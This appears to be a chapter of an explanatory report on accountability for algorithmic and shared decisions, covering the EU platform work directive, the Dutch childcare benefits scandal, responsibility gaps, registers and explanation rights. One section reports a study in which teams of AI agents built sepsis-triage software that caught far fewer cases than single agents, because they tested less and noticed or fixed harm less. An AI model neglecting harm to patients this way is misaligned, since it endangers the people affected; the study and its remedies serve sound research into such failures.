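Article 9 covers the invented courier ranking above. The platform must disclose the main parameters of a system, their relative importance, and the grounds for suspending an account or refusing payment. Workers get a concise version by their first working day and can request a detailed one. The platform must also tell them before it makes a change that affects working conditions. Courier A would learn about the new weights in advance, but the article sets no minimum notice period, so a message sent the evening before might be enough. Workers can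 also take their ratings with them to another platform.

Article 10 requires human oversight. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how individual decisions affect workers and involve their representatives in doing so. It must have enough staff with the competence, training and authority to override the software, and it may not dismiss or discipline them for doing this job. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or a violation of someone's rights, the platform must take the steps needed to prevent such decisions, which may include changing or withdrawing the system. The protection from dismissal may help reviewers resist the kind of pressure the Dutch guidance described at an insurer.

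Article 11 gives individuals a right to an explanation and a contact person to discuss the decision with. A platform that suspends an account or refuses payment must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then request a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks, or pay compensation if it cannot. But the two weeks for correction run from the original decision, so a driver who requests a review on day 10 may not get an answer until day 24, ten days after the deadline for correcting the mistake.

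Article 12 covers health and safety and protects only employees. A platform must assess whether its systems cause accidents or psychological strain, and may not use them in ways that put undue pressure on workers. A bonus that a courier can earn only by cycling dangerously fast would be a good test of this rule.

Articles 13 to 15 cover consultation. A platform must inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to introduce these systems or substantially change their use. The representatives can bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert if the cost is proportionate. If there are no representatives, the platform only has to inform the employees directly. People who represent the self-employed can obtain much of the information and request reviews, but they have no right to be consulted under Article 13.

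### Which decisions need a human

Under Article 10(5), only a person may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or make any other decision of "equivalent detriment". Software may still assign jobs, set prices and calculate ratings. It may also refuse payment for a job if the refusal is less serious than a suspension, but the worker can then demand reasons and a review.

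This rule is stricter than the GDPR, because a platform cannot avoid it by arguing that automation is necessary for the contract. It would also remain in force under the proposed changes to Article 22. A human would have to decide all three kinds of deactivation in the Uber case, including the brief ones. The rule makes no exception for emergencies, so a platform needs somebody on duty even at two in the morning if it wants to be able to block a driver accused of assault.

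The difficult cases are those in which a worker's account stays open but their income may still disappear, such as when a ranking system moves a courier from the top of the list to the bottom. A court could call this an equivalent detriment, but the courier would first have to prove it. Wang points out that a worker who slowly becomes less visible has no single decision to challenge, and suggests that platforms keep dated records of changes in ranking and of the work available at the time.

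Article 10(5) also does not specify how much the human has to do. The experiments on oversight described earlier give little reason to expect that an employee who sees a fraud flag and a "confirm" button will catch many mistakes. Such mistakes may be common. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third reported that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. These figures are self-reported, and deactivated workers may be more willing to answer such a survey.

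### Four countries out of 27

A directive generally binds private companies only once a country has put it into national law. In *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, Stawiska (2026) reported for the news site EUobserver that all but four member states missed the deadline of 2 December 2026. The four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to Haász's (2026) summary of that report. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had named all of these except Lithuania.

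Among the other countries, Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive. France, where the Uber case began, was still drafting its law. Germany and Denmark were among eight countries that had not published a draft. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reported that the European Commission had urged governments to implement the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Commission can take governments that do not to court. For now, a driver in Paris whom Uber suspends depends mainly on the GDPR.

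### One driver or all of them

Most of the rights in Articles 9 to 11 belong to individuals. They help a driver whom the software has mistaken for someone else, because the driver has evidence that the platform lacks. They help much less when the rule itself is bad. A courier who asks why they received few offers may get an accurate answer, such as "your acceptance rate was 60%", but still have no say in whether acceptance rate should affect offers. Individual appeals against Robodebt had the same weakness.

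Workers can also learn little about a rule from one person's data. To find out whether an app offers less work to people who have been ill, somebody has to compare many workers, so individual data requests tend to turn into collective projects, as they did for the French drivers.

| Right | Who uses it | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and review | The worker, sometimes through a representative | One decision |
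| Consultation | Workers' representatives | The rule, if the company is persuaded |
| Access to an expert | Workers' representatives | How well they understand the rule |
| Co-determination | A works council, in countries such as Germany | The rule, because the company needs the council's consent |
| Collective agreement | A union and a company or employers' association | The rule, in a contract that both can enforce |

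Consultation under the directive means an exchange of views, so the company has to listen but can then do what it planned. A German works council, which employees elect to represent them within a company, has more power. An employer needs its agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and if they cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. A works council that has to assess AI can also call in an expert at the employer's expense, without first proving that it needs one.

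But a works council can only bargain with an employer, and the company that employs a courier may not control the app. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) examines subcontracting in German food delivery, where couriers may work for an intermediary while the platform's software directs them. The couriers could elect a works council at the intermediary, but the intermediary does not set the software's weights. Article 3 of the directive requires countries to give these workers equal protection. Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat, has suggested going further and making platforms employ their couriers directly, and Bronowicka and Kocher support this.

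In Spain, unions have bargained over the software itself. The country's 2021 "rider law" presumed that delivery riders were employees and gave workers' representatives the right to know the parameters and rules of algorithms that affect working conditions. That December, Just Eat signed an agreement for its Spanish riders with the country's two largest unions, CCOO and UGT. It regulated pay and hours, and required Just Eat to explain how its algorithms organise the work, to keep them under human supervision, and not to use data in them, such as sex or nationality, that could lead to discrimination. A joint committee of company and union representatives receives and discusses the information.

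This changed who takes part in the discussion more clearly than it changed the algorithm. Just Eat can still choose the weights, and the committee has no veto. But the unions can object to a parameter on behalf of all riders, without waiting for one to lose income and file a complaint. They also have something to offer in exchange, because they bargain with the company over pay and hours.

Self-employed workers have found it harder to bargain collectively because competition law can treat an agreement among them on prices as a cartel. In 2022 the European Commission said in guidelines that it would not object to collective agreements on working conditions by self-employed people who work alone, including those on platforms. Article 25 of the directive now asks governments to promote bargaining and to help workers use their rights over algorithms.

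### Cost and secrecy

Platforms' loudest complaints about cost concern employment status. In 2023 Uber warned that reclassifying drivers as employees could raise fares by up to 40% and force it to leave hundreds of European cities. Uber has a stake in that forecast, which is of little use for estimating the cost of explaining a ranking or having someone review a suspension. Those duties are cheaper, but they are a greater burden for a small platform, which needs somebody on duty at night even if it suspends only two people a month. This chapter of the directive makes few allowances for a platform's size, apart from the 250-worker threshold for paying experts.

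The trade-secret objection is that a competitor could copy a good matching system, and a dishonest driver who knows exactly what triggers a fraud flag could stay just below the threshold. The second concern is more serious because honest drivers and customers would bear the losses from fraud. It justifies withholding exact thresholds but not the accusation itself, because a driver can hardly contest a suspension for "irregular activity" without knowing which trips it refers to. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023, when it refused to let Uber rely on trade secrets to leave deactivated drivers without an explanation.

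The directive broadly follows this division. Article 9 requires platforms to disclose the main parameters and their relative importance, but not the source code. In court, Article 21 lets the judge order a platform to disclose confidential evidence under protective measures.

Consultation may be the weaker point. Article 13 relies on an older EU directive on consulting employees, which lets a company bind representatives and their experts to confidentiality. This is a sensible way to let them examine a fraud model without making it public. But the older directive also lets a company withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the business, and a platform that regards its matching system as its main asset has an obvious reason to make that argument.

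## Who answers for a shared decision that goes wrong?

The claimant in the invented benefit system lost her higher rate because her son's bank statements still came to her address. An analyst wrote the rule about post, an engineer at the vendor coded it, a manager approved the system, and a caseworker signed the letter. Each can truthfully say that the mistake would not have happened without the others. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for it.

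Thompson preferred to judge each person by what they contributed and whether they could fairly plead ignorance or compulsion. He rejected blaming whoever is in charge, because that can be unfair to a minister who knew nothing and had no reason to ask. He also rejected blaming everyone involved, because that treats the official who objected the same way as the one who pushed the plan through.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines make the problem worse. The maker or operator of a machine normally answers for it because they can predict and control what it does. If the machine changes its own behaviour as it learns, they may not be able to do either, and blaming them seems unfair. Matthias called this a responsibility gap. Philosophers still disagree about how serious it is. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, contrast "fatalists" such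 as Matthias, who think nobody can close the gap, with "deflationists" such as Peter Königs, who think existing institutions can cope with it.

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different problem, the "moral crumple zone". The nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Accounts of the crash stressed the pilots' errors, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

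After the same mistake, it can be true that nobody deserves the blame, as in Matthias's cases, and that someone is blamed anyway, as in Elish's. The claimant knows only the name of the caseworker who signed her letter, and that caseworker probably had the least say in the rule.

### Liability without a culprit

An organisation can answer for a decision even if nobody identifies an individual at fault. The organisation chose to use the software, even if it could not predict what the software would do. It also gains from any savings and can test the system or switch it off. Courts have long made employers pay for wrongs that their employees commit at work, and some laws, such as those on defective products, impose liability without fault. Bovens's definition of accountability also allows the actor to be an organisation. The Australian government announced refunds of Robodebt debts calculated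 by income averaging in 2020, six years before the National Anti-Corruption Commission reported on individual officials.

This reply works better for compensation than for blame. A public agency pays damages with taxpayers' money, so an official who ignored a legal warning may lose nothing. Someone the agency wrongly accused of fraud may also want to know who did it and why, and they cannot learn that from a payment.

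### What counts as human control

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out what must be in place before a decision so that somebody can fairly answer for it afterwards. Their account of "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons, has two conditions. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The *tracing* condition requires that its outcomes trace back to at least one person in its design or use who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

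Suppose a caseworker opens an investigation by approving a risk score. The relevant reason to investigate is that the claimant may not be entitled to the money. An auditor could test tracking, meaning whether the system responds to relevant reasons, by changing one fact at a time in an invented claim. If the score falls when the claimant's son moves out, the system is responding to a relevant fact, but if it rises because the son's bank still uses the old address, it is responding to an irrelevant one. The tracking condition applies to the people and the software together, so the caseworker can correct this error if she has the file and the time to read it.

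The caseworker does not meet the tracing condition if she sees a number without knowing how often such numbers are wrong. The manager who chose the threshold may still meet it if he studied the model's errors and accepted that he would answer for them. But if he relied on the vendor's brochure, the agency may have a human signature on every decision even though nobody meets the condition. The agency's records may not reveal this. Solozobov (2026) points out in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that a log of human overrides is not enough to tell a real review from a ceremonial one.

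Deciding which reasons are relevant is the harder part of the account. If an agency has to recover a fixed sum every year, a model that finds the most recoverable mistakes serves the agency's reasons well, but not the purpose of the benefit. The Dutch tax authority worked under such a target.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and reclaimed their childcare allowance. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) traces the affair to the law. From 2005 the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment set the conditions for the allowance, and a department of the tax authority, under the Ministry of Finance, paid and recovered it. The Council of State, which advises on bills, had recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases. The cabinet refused, in effect because it wanted the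 department to operate like a machine, and parliament passed the law without a general hardship clause.

The department then applied the law in an "all or nothing" way. If parents had made an error or not paid their full contribution, it cut their allowance to zero and reclaimed all of it. Suppose childcare costs €11,000 a year, the allowance covers €10,000, and the parents pay only €800 of the remaining €1,000. Under a proportionate rule, the department would reclaim about €182, because 98% of the bill was paid, but under "all or nothing" it would reclaim the full €10,000. If officials suspected malice or gross negligence, they also refused a personal repayment plan. The family had 24 months to repay, at about €417 a month in this example, and could lose its car or its home.

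Pressure to find fraud grew in 2013, after news broke that a Bulgarian gang had obtained benefits using fake addresses. The department received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup that amount every year by reducing incorrect payments. A new team was supposed to pursue the organisers of large-scale fraud, but the department stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents, sometimes without warning, before investigating them individually.

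A risk model also selected applications for officials to check by hand. It learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators, including Dutch citizenship. Officials could ask for more documents, so the model influenced who had to prove their entitlement, while the all-or-nothing rule turned a small mistake into a large debt. Removing the model would not have helped the parents caught by the group investigations, and an unbiased model would still have exposed people to the same rule.

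Ministers testified that they had not known what was happening. Frans Weekers, the state secretary of Finance until early 2014, supported the new team but said he was unaware that the department stopped allowances on a large scale. Lodewijk Asscher, the Minister of Social Affairs, approved a project that aimed to close bad childminding agencies by stopping parents' allowances, but said he had not realised what he was approving.

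By Thompson's standard, ignorance excuses a minister only if he had no good reason to find out. In early 2013, Asscher's officials told him that parents in one case had to repay large sums, and he asked no further questions.

The administrative courts upheld the all-or-nothing approach until 23 October 2019, when the judicial division of the Council of State ended it. The division's chairman, Bart Jan van Ettekoven, later testified that the tax authority had always reported that parents would get a payment arrangement, according to NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023). This may explain why judges underestimated the harm, but not the legal interpretation, which the 2020 House of Representatives committee considered harsher than the law required.

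### What each forum could establish

Several forums examined the scandal before a civil court considered the children's claims. The table compares five of them, based on the 2020 report and *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the House of Representatives' report from a second, broader parliamentary inquiry.

| Forum | What it established | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| National Ombudsman, 2017 | The tax authority had treated 232 families with disproportionate harshness | How many other families it had treated in the same way |
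| Council of State, 2019 | The all-or-nothing approach had to end | Who would answer for the years in which judges had upheld it |
| Data protection authority, 2020 | The model's use of nationality was discriminatory, at least from March 2016 to October 2018 | Which parents ended up in debt because of it |
| Parliamentary committee, 2020 | The legislature, the administration and the courts had breached basic principles of the rule of law | The role of lower-ranking officials, blacklists and risk profiles, which were outside its remit |
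| Parliamentary inquiry, 2024 | All three branches of government had failed, and MPs had helped to drive the tough fraud policy | Criminal guilt and damages, which only courts can decide |

The Ombudsman's finding had little effect at first because Menno Snel, who became state secretary of Finance that October, saw it as an isolated case. He began to doubt this only in March 2019. The 2020 committee could question ministers under oath, but it received some documents late and others incomplete, and it had to finish within months. It left the risk profiles to the data protection authority, so neither body examined how the model, the debts and the ministers' decisions were connected.

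The cabinet resigned in January 2021 in response to the committee's report. DutchNews' *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021) describes the resignation as a gesture meant to show responsibility. It was a real but imprecise consequence, because ministers who had never dealt with childcare resigned along with those who had, and the prime minister, Mark Rutte, went on to lead the next cabinet.

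The number of victims is still in dispute. In 2021 DutchNews reported that at least 10,000 people had been labelled as fraudsters. Its *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) refers to tens of thousands of parents and reports that social workers removed over 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes. These figures do not show how many of the children would have stayed at home without the debts.

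By June 2026, the state had compensated 44,000 people. But NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that seven people closely involved told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of those compensated were not victims. The government had counted parents as victims if the tax authority had stopped their allowance without first sending a letter. Records showed that many had received one, but state secretaries did not let staff use these records. The ministry replied that people had widely assumed the records were incomplete and that it had decided to believe the parents. It did not explicitly deny the newspaper's findings, but argued that nobody could establish the number without reassessing every file.

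If the sources are right, the state paid at least €600 million to people who were not victims, since each received €30,000 or more. Believing parents was defensible after years of wrongly accusing them, because turning away a real victim a second time is worse than paying someone who is not one. But the extra cases contributed to delays in helping real victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), which also reports that the ministry will not reclaim the money.

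Some victims are still waiting for compensation beyond the standard amount. In September 2026 one foundation was handling about 300 of these claims a month and needed to handle 675 to meet the government's target for the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

Civil courts can decide what the state owes a particular family, but they work slowly. A court in Almelo ruled in 2023 that the state had acted unlawfully towards one couple. An independent investigation established only in September 2026 that the scandal had caused the family's psychological harm, which Hart van Nederland's *Doorbraak voor toeslagenouders* (2026) calls a first.

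In November 2026 a court in The Hague ruled in an interim judgment that the state had also acted unlawfully towards the children of one affected mother. Van Arendonk (2026) reports in *Rechter oordeelt* that the court found the state could have foreseen that years of debt collection would harm them. The court did not have to decide which official should have foreseen it. On 3 December three MPs questioned the state secretary of Finance about the ruling, and the state secretary now has to answer to parliament for it too (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

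### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga's preprint, from April 2026, presents a proof that nobody can allocate responsibility properly once AI agents become autonomous enough. It models people and AI agents as a network, with an arrow from one to another if the first can influence the second. It then sets four conditions, or axioms, that should hold for every type of outcome:

- **Attributability:** an agent is responsible only if its action changed the probability of the outcome.
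- **Foreseeability bound:** an agent's share of the responsibility cannot exceed the probability of the outcome, given what the agent knew and did.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one agent's share reaches a fixed minimum above zero.
- **Completeness:** all the shares add up to 1.

"Single-locus" accountability here means that responsibility belongs to individual agents, including AI agents, and not to groups. It can still be divided among several agents.

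The theorem concerns networks with a *mixed cycle*, a loop of arrows that includes at least one person and one AI agent. A model that sends cases to an official and learns from her verdicts forms such a loop with her. C_min is the smallest mixed cycle in the network, and |C_min| is the number of agents in it.

Each AI agent also has two autonomy scores between 0 and 1. *Executive autonomy* is the probability that it does something outside the range of actions its human supervisor would approve. *Epistemic autonomy* is the share of the information in its beliefs that the supervisor's own beliefs do not reveal. The two scores multiplied together give its compound autonomy, and Λ is the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in a mixed cycle. According to the theorem, no allocation satisfies all four axioms if

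Λ > 1 − 1/|C_min|.

The proof starts with an outcome that only the members of the smallest cycle can affect, so attributability gives everyone else a share of zero. A lemma limits each member's foresight to 1 − Λ. The foreseeability bound then limits the members' combined share to |C_min| × (1 − Λ), which is less than 1 when Λ is above the threshold. Completeness requires the shares to total exactly 1, so the axioms contradict each other. The proof does not need non-vacuity.

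The threshold is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 for a cycle of two and 1 − 1/10 = 0.9 for a cycle of ten. If Λ is 0.8, each member can carry at most 0.2 of the responsibility. A pair can then carry at most 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, so 60% belongs to nobody, while a group of ten can carry up to 10 × 0.2 = 2, which is more than enough. In this model, involving more people makes responsibility easier to allocate, the reverse of Thompson's problem.

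This odd result comes from the foreseeability bound, which treats a probability as a share of blame. Suppose a driver races through a red light with a 1% chance of hitting someone, and hits a pedestrian. Under the bound, the driver is at most 1% responsible. Most people and most courts would hold the driver fully responsible for taking the risk.

The lemma is also flawed. Suppose there are only two types of outcome, a wrongful debt and no wrongful debt. For any member of the cycle, the probabilities of the two outcomes must add up to 1. But the lemma limits both to 1 − Λ, because an outsider who cannot change the probability of one cannot change the probability of the other. If Λ is 0.8, both would have to be 0.2 or less, which is impossible. This happens whenever Λ is above 0.5, and the theorem never applies below that. The simulations of 3,000 artificial networks do not resolve this contradiction,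 since Tibebu and Shemtaga intended them only to check that the model is internally consistent. The argument therefore supports only a conditional claim, that some responsibility is left over if everyone's foresight is very low and foresight limits responsibility.

In practice, institutions do not need to place responsibility with a single party. Under joint and several liability, which Tibebu and Shemtaga cite as a precedent for distributed accountability, each of several wrongdoers can be liable for the whole of an indivisible loss. If an agency and its vendor together cause a loss of €60,000, the claimant can demand the full amount from either, though she cannot collect it twice. The agency and the vendor can dispute their shares later. The court in The Hague likewise attributed foresight to the Dutch state, although ministers had testified that they personally did not foresee the harm.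 Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that their result no longer holds if accountability requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome. The theorem is therefore a better argument against dividing all responsibility among individuals than against holding organisations accountable.

### When the hands are software

Organisations can now also assign work to teams of AI agents, programs based on language models that plan and carry out tasks. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether such teams behave as safely as a single agent based on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because reaching 95% meant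 catching at least 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients, which costs at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between patient safety and the cost limit.

The team had eight coders and a project manager who divided the work into eight parts. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and about 5 or less for the two weaker models. But when the agents built a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An operator therefore cannot infer from a model's capability, or from how it behaves when working alone, how safely a team of its copies will act.

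In the sepsis task, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team across the models. Much of this gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which people or agents in a group leave a problem to the others. In the transcripts, teams tested the complete software less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these three behaviours, the gap fell to 4 points. The explanation was weaker for the news recommender, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

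Srinivasan and colleagues tried the obvious remedies, and many did not work reliably. They had agents review each other's code, added reviewers instructed to look for safety problems, told every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system, and had coders report concerns to the manager. A group chat helped somewhat with two models in the sepsis task.

The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down safety requirements for the whole system and make one coder the safety lead, with the power to change any file. This brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents for every model. It also worked in the news task for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. A safety lead alone often helped, but less consistently. In a third set of tasks, which involved writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the ethics scores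 of Opus 4.1 teams above those of a single agent.

A safety lead's authority matters as much as the title. In the arrangement where coders reported concerns to a manager, the manager could read the files but not change them. An organisation that names a responsible person without giving them the means to act also creates a moral crumple zone. The Dutch ministries had a similar division, with one making childcare allowance policy and another recovering the money, but an experiment on software cannot show that a safety lead would have helped them.

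The experiment has other limits. All five models were versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, and one of them, Sonnet 4.6, also judged the transcripts. The goals conflicted by design, so safer software always meant higher costs, and a hospital might not want the most cautious system. Software acting as a safety lead cannot pay damages, lose its job or appear before an inquiry. If it sends home a patient with sepsis, the hospital still has to answer for using it.

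## How can outsiders find out about a shared decision and challenge it?

People cannot hold an organisation to account for software they don't know it uses. Claimants who request an advance from the Department for Work and Pensions face this problem when a model selects their request to go to an employee, since even the employee does not know that a model selected it. The table lists the six main tools available to outsiders, ordered roughly by how closely each lets them examine a single decision.

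| Tool | What an outsider learns | What an outsider can prove with it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Software played a part in the decision | That the legal duties for such software apply |
| Public register | Which systems an organisation uses, and for what | That a system exists, and how the organisation describes it |
| Impact assessment | Which risks the organisation considered | That it overlooked a risk or promised a safeguard |
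| Audit | How the system performs over many cases | That errors or disparities form a pattern |
| Individual explanation | The data and rules behind one decision | That a fact was wrong or irrelevant |
| Appeal | The organisation's answer to a challenge | That the decision was wrong and has to change |

Without a notice, a person who receives a refusal letter would not know to ask for more information, though the notice itself cannot show that anything went wrong. Registers are more useful to people who follow an agency for years, such as journalists and councillors.

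### What a register entry leaves out

Dutch public bodies list their algorithms in online registers, partly so that citizens and organisations can check what the government does. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) tested how well one entry serves this purpose. The entry describes Avola, a tool that helps a city's caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules translated from the legislation and does not learn from past cases. Legal experts check the translation, and the caseworker makes the decision.

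The study had eight participants: four municipal employees, two staff from a municipal ombudsman, and two from civil society organisations. Six took part in the mapping workshops. They received a diagram of Avola and the bodies around it, drawn mainly from the register, and marked what was missing or unclear. The municipal staff and the outsiders worked in separate three-hour sessions. De Troya and colleagues then merged the six maps and used a method from industrial safety engineering to work out how a wrong refusal could get past every safeguard.

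The civil society staff wanted to know who had carried out the risk assessments, when, and whether the results still applied to the current version of Avola. They also added complaint channels missing from the entry, such as the data protection authority and the civil courts. Municipal staff added political context by explaining that aldermen commission both Avola and the register. The ombudsman's staff added the least. One of them thought the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power", because the entry starts from the system rather than from what happened to a citizen, as an ombudsman would.

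The entry recorded only that the city had done two risk assessments, not their results. De Troya and colleagues obtained the one on fundamental rights and found no evidence of violations. But the city had no figure for Avola's errors, and the assessment called them "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

Their analysis shows why the missing figure matters. Suppose an out-of-date record leads Avola to recommend a refusal, and the caseworker accepts it because the tool is said to just apply the law. The citizen's complaint goes back to the same caseworker. If nobody combines the complaints, the developer never learns that the same fault has affected others. The ombudsman asks for documents, but they mention "legal tests" without describing them, so a lawsuit would lack evidence too.

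This chain of events is hypothetical, and nobody showed that Avola had wrongly refused anyone. The study included no claimants or caseworkers. Its findings about the entry are firmer, because anyone can check that the results of the assessments are missing.

Registers may do more good inside an agency than outside it. De Troya and colleagues cite research by Nieuwenhuizen, who found that registers have a "disciplinary effect" because staff must take stock of their systems and the risks to fill in an entry. An empty field can also help outsiders. If a councillor sees that the city has no error rate for a system, they can ask the city to measure it.

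### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, issued in 2019, requires federal departments to assess a system before they use it, through a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and to publish the result. The answers are weighted, and the total score as a share of the maximum determines which of four levels the system falls into.

| Level | Score | Expected effect on people | Who can take the final decision |
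|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | Software or a person |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Software or a person |
| III | 51–75% | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A person |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A person |

Higher levels also bring stricter requirements, including for peer review and approval. The level depends on the department's own answers, so a department that underestimates the harm reduces its duties.

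*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared one assessment with the experiences of visa applicants. Canada's immigration department uses a model to sort overseas applications for temporary resident (visitor) visas by complexity. The model can find a routine applicant eligible without an officer, although an officer still checks whether the person is admissible to Canada. Only officers can refuse an application, and they do not see the model's rules or analysis.

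The department placed the system at level II. The National Research Council, a federal research body, reviewed the model and praised its use of a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that a person can read. The council also recommended trying more complex models, but the department kept the decision tree because it is easier to explain.

Outsiders can use these documents to hold the department to its own rules. If an applicant could show that the software had refused a visa by itself, they could use the published assessment to prove that the department had broken its rule. The documents are much less useful for checking fairness. Only nine of the 65 questions about risk ask for a long answer, and many of the records behind the safeguards are not public. The assessment mentions tests for gender bias but contains little about nationality, which applicants worry about more.

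To study the applicants' side, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration. They used software to group the posts by topic, then closely read the three groups specific to these visas, which made up about 5% of the posts. One poster's friend had been refused a transit visa for a layover of about four hours. The letter cited insufficient assets, although he had reported C$1,500 for the stay, and the poster wondered how much would have been enough. Others compared waiting times because the official estimate had risen from about 210 days to over 390. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her when she gave birth in November and did not know whether another refusal would hurt their chances later.

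Das and colleagues describe three gaps between the assessment and these accounts. Officials can read the model's logic, while applicants have to guess it from each other's results. The department describes a uniform procedure, but applicants suspect that their passport or place of application affects how they are treated. The department rated the effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", although a long wait can make someone lose a job offer or miss a family visit.

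The first gap is the best supported. About 160 posts by people who chose to write on Reddit cannot show how applicants in general fare, and the posters rarely mentioned an algorithm. Refusals by officers and an ordinary backlog would have prompted many of the same questions. To find out whether the model makes some nationalities wait longer, somebody would have to compare similar applications from before and after it was introduced.

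Outsiders would need an audit to find out about a shared decision, and an audit needs records that only the department has. The Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) therefore wants agencies to be open about their systems with elected representatives and outside reviewers. Audit offices, ombudsmen and journalists would investigate independently and report to parliament or the public.

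### The right to an explanation

An audit of a whole system may not help someone who wants to know why a company turned them down. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked for an explanation under Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions covered by Article 22. The dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice as case C-203/22.

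In February 2025 the Court ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand either. The Court suggested that a company could explain how far different data would have changed the result. It reasoned that the right to an explanation exists so that people can contest a decision, which they cannot do effectively without knowing the reasons for it.

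The ruling concerns decisions without meaningful human involvement. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person bases on output from most of the listed high-risk systems. Someone affected by such a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the software's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on them, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

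Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a candidate rejected by a recruiter who used CV-ranking software could learn what the ranking contributed to the decision, though the article does not expressly require the recruiter to disclose the software's weights. The Act's main duties for high-risk systems have been delayed, so anyone who invokes Article 86 before December 2027 may face a dispute over whether it applies yet.

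In April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance on explaining fully automated decisions, which Hogan Lovells summarises in *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). Under the draft, organisations should always offer a *general* explanation of how the process works, which categories of data it uses and how much each factor counts overall, usually before the decision. They provide a *specific* explanation of one person's result on request. It includes the data used as factors, their weight in that case, the steps the algorithm took, any intermediate scores, and how the data led to the decision.

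The draft recommends presenting this in layers, with the decision, its consequences and the person's rights first and the details a click away. Organisations should avoid words such as "may" and "possibly", which an Amsterdam court found unclear.

### One refused loan, explained

Suppose an online lender scores applications out of 100 and approves those with at least 50 points. Its application form gives the general explanation. Income counts for up to 35 points, the size of the loan for up to 30, the applicant's payment record for up to 20 and time in the current job for up to 15. An applicant asks for €12,000, and the software refuses. When she asks why, the lender sends this first layer:

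> We have refused your application for a loan of €12,000. Our software made this decision, and no employee took part. The size of the loan and your income counted most against you. You can apply again at any time. You also have the right to ask an employee to review the decision, to give us your view and to contest the result, and you can do so by replying to this message. You can select "How we decided" to see the data we used and how we calculated your score.

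The second layer contains the calculation:

| Factor | Data we used | Source | Your points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income after tax | €2,400 | Your payslip | 22 of 35 |
| Size of the loan | €12,000, or five times your monthly income | Your application | 8 of 30 |
| Payment record | One unpaid phone bill of €85 | Credit agency | 11 of 20 |
| Time in your job | Seven months | Your application | 5 of 15 |
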